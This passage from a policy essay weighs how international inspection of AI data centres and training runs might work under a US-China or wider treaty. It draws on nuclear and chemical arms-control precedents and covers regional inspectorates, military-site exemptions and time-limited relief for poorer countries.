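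Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's official account of their meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism.

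Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Counting a country's chips could not confirm that it keeps this promise, because the promise concerns what officers do. Three days before the meeting, the American government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

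On this record, neither government is likely to accept top-tier inspection soon. Trump is the more obvious obstacle because he rejects international regulation outright. China's leaders call for international rules, but this carries little risk for them while the United States is refusing, and they have not publicly offered to let inspectors in.

### The joint paper of November 2026

Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. It draws on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could work together on verification, then examines how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. For example, nobody can verify that a company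 "develops AI responsibly", but inspectors might verify that a given site ran no training job above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in March.

The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Among the measures in existing proposals, audits and visits would count as oversight, cryptographic records and reruns of declared work as proof, and network taps or power meters as infrastructure. The combination matters for a treaty between rivals because each approach exposes different information. An auditor has to see documents and talk to staff, while a power meter reveals little beyond how busy a site is.

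Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop the tools in ways that both trust. Chinese and American engineers would each worry about a tap designed in the other's country. The paper commits neither government to anything, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

China would also need someone to run its side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and forces with a stake in the subject, none of which it finds to have clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. According to the paper, the talks will take at least one to two years and produce several layers of technical and political arrangements instead of a single arms control treaty.

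### Countries outside the bargain

Most countries have few advanced chips, so a compute-based treaty would require little of them beyond a short declaration. Their main question would be what they get in return. The draft by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe AI applications while stopping more dangerous development. That resembles the NPT's offer of peaceful nuclear technology, except that countries would only keep access to applications they can already use.

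Countries that host foreign data centres would have a harder time accepting inspection. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American owner. Inspectors would need Malaysia's permission to enter, the owner's help to read the instruments and the Chinese company's records to learn what the chips did. Malaysia would have to host inspections of work that is not its own. The United States is already restricting such rentals. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that in November the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. A host government could reasonably ask whether inspectors would be enforcing the treaty or American export policy.

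Other governments may also fear that the United States and China will settle the rules between themselves and expect everyone else to trust the results, as nuclear powers do when they inspect only each other. Under the draft treaty, both countries would receive everything the inspectors learned, and each could block a challenge inspection.

China has made a similar complaint about American alliances. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). China also wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026), but in September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international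 bodies to assert central control over AI. China's position appeals to countries with few chips, which have a vote at the UN, but it would make an inspection deal with the United States alone awkward for China to explain.

### One rule for every site

The Chemical Weapons Convention ties a site's duties to what it makes, which suggests one way to make heavy inspection acceptable. An AI treaty could apply one table of thresholds to every data centre in the world. The United States and China would have most of the top-tier sites, but no article would name them, and a site would leave the tier if its owner removed enough chips. This would avoid the permanent legal classes that India attacked as "nuclear apartheid".

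The choice of unit would still favour some states over others. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. If Huawei's chips needed twice as much electricity for the same computing, a threshold of 10 megawatts would cover an American site at about 10,000 H100-equivalents and a Chinese site at only about 5,000.

Military sites are a more serious problem. OPCW inspectors can enter Britain's military laboratory at Porton Down partly because the convention bans chemical weapons for everyone, so Britain has no arsenal there to protect. No treaty bans AI in armed forces, and both leading states want to use it. If the rule exempted military data centres, a government could move forbidden training into them, and the treaty would repeat the largest gap in NPT inspections. If the rule covered those sites, one or both governments would probably refuse to sign.

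### Rivals inspecting each other

Reciprocal inspection fits what the US and Chinese governments say they want. Bessent speaks of "balance and reciprocity", and Chinese officials speak of respect and equality. The United States and the Soviet Union showed that rivals will accept deep inspection on these terms. They also showed that a state may even offer a site of little interest for inspection to keep the exchange equal, as the United States did in Utah.

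The exchange would be less equal in what each side learned. Ten visits to sites the size of Horinger would show American inspectors less computing capacity than a single visit to Colossus 2 would show Chinese ones. More importantly, the inspectors at Votkinsk learned the length of a missile, which was no help in building one. An AI inspector who saw training code would see part of what it takes to build the system, and the country that was behind would gain more from this. Americans who regard their lead as the best defence would find this a strong reason to refuse.

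The two governments could limit the exchange to chips, power and network traffic. This would expose much less, but inspectors would know what a site could do and have only weak evidence of what it did. The inspections would also end if either side stopped taking part, as Russia did with New START's inspections, unless an international body had its own right to stay.

### Regional inspectors

Regional inspectorates make the most sense for middle-sized states and for states that host data centres, because few of them could afford their own specialists. Euratom, a regional body with legal power over companies, can inspect every civilian nuclear site in its area, whoever owns it. Host countries could share inspectors in a similar way and negotiate with foreign owners together.

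ABACC worked because Argentina and Brazil had similar industries and each had reason to worry about the other. Hosts of data centres, by contrast, compete for the same foreign investment, and an inspectorate known for strictness could lead investors to build the next data centre in another region. The inspectorate's members would therefore share an interest in lenient inspection, and they would lack the mutual suspicion that helps keep Argentine and Brazilian inspectors honest. A global inspectorate could check their work, as the IAEA does, but this would reduce the savings.

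Regional inspection would be of almost no use for the top tier. Neither the United States nor China has a neighbour with a comparable AI industry, and neither would be likely to trust a regional agency whose inspectors came from the other's allies.

### Relief that runs out

Poorer countries could receive lighter duties for a fixed time, along with money and training. The climate agreements suggest that lighter duties can help bring them into a common system, but also that countries can easily ignore a duty to name an end date. The IAEA's original small quantities protocol had no end date at all, and some states still had it twenty years after the agency's board replaced it. Lighter duties in an AI treaty should therefore end automatically unless the country applies to renew them.

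Help with reporting under an AI treaty would need to continue beyond a single report, whereas project funding under the Paris Agreement has often ended after one. Registering a few hundred chips takes little expertise, so the aid might be better spent on permanent staff who could judge what a new data centre was doing.

Lightly inspected countries could become places to hide. A late climate report does little harm, but unused computing allowances could add up. If 80 countries could each keep 1,000 H100-equivalents without monitoring, linking them all would provide 80,000, enough to complete a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run in less than four days at the usual efficiency. Linking that many sites would be difficult, and dividing the chips among a handful of countries would draw less attention.

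A fixed schedule is also a poor way to decide when relief should end, because a country can import thousands of chips in a few months. It would be safer to end relief as soon as tracked deliveries took the country above a set total. But that total would not include chips that left the factory before tracking began, and a country with relief would be an obvious place to send them.
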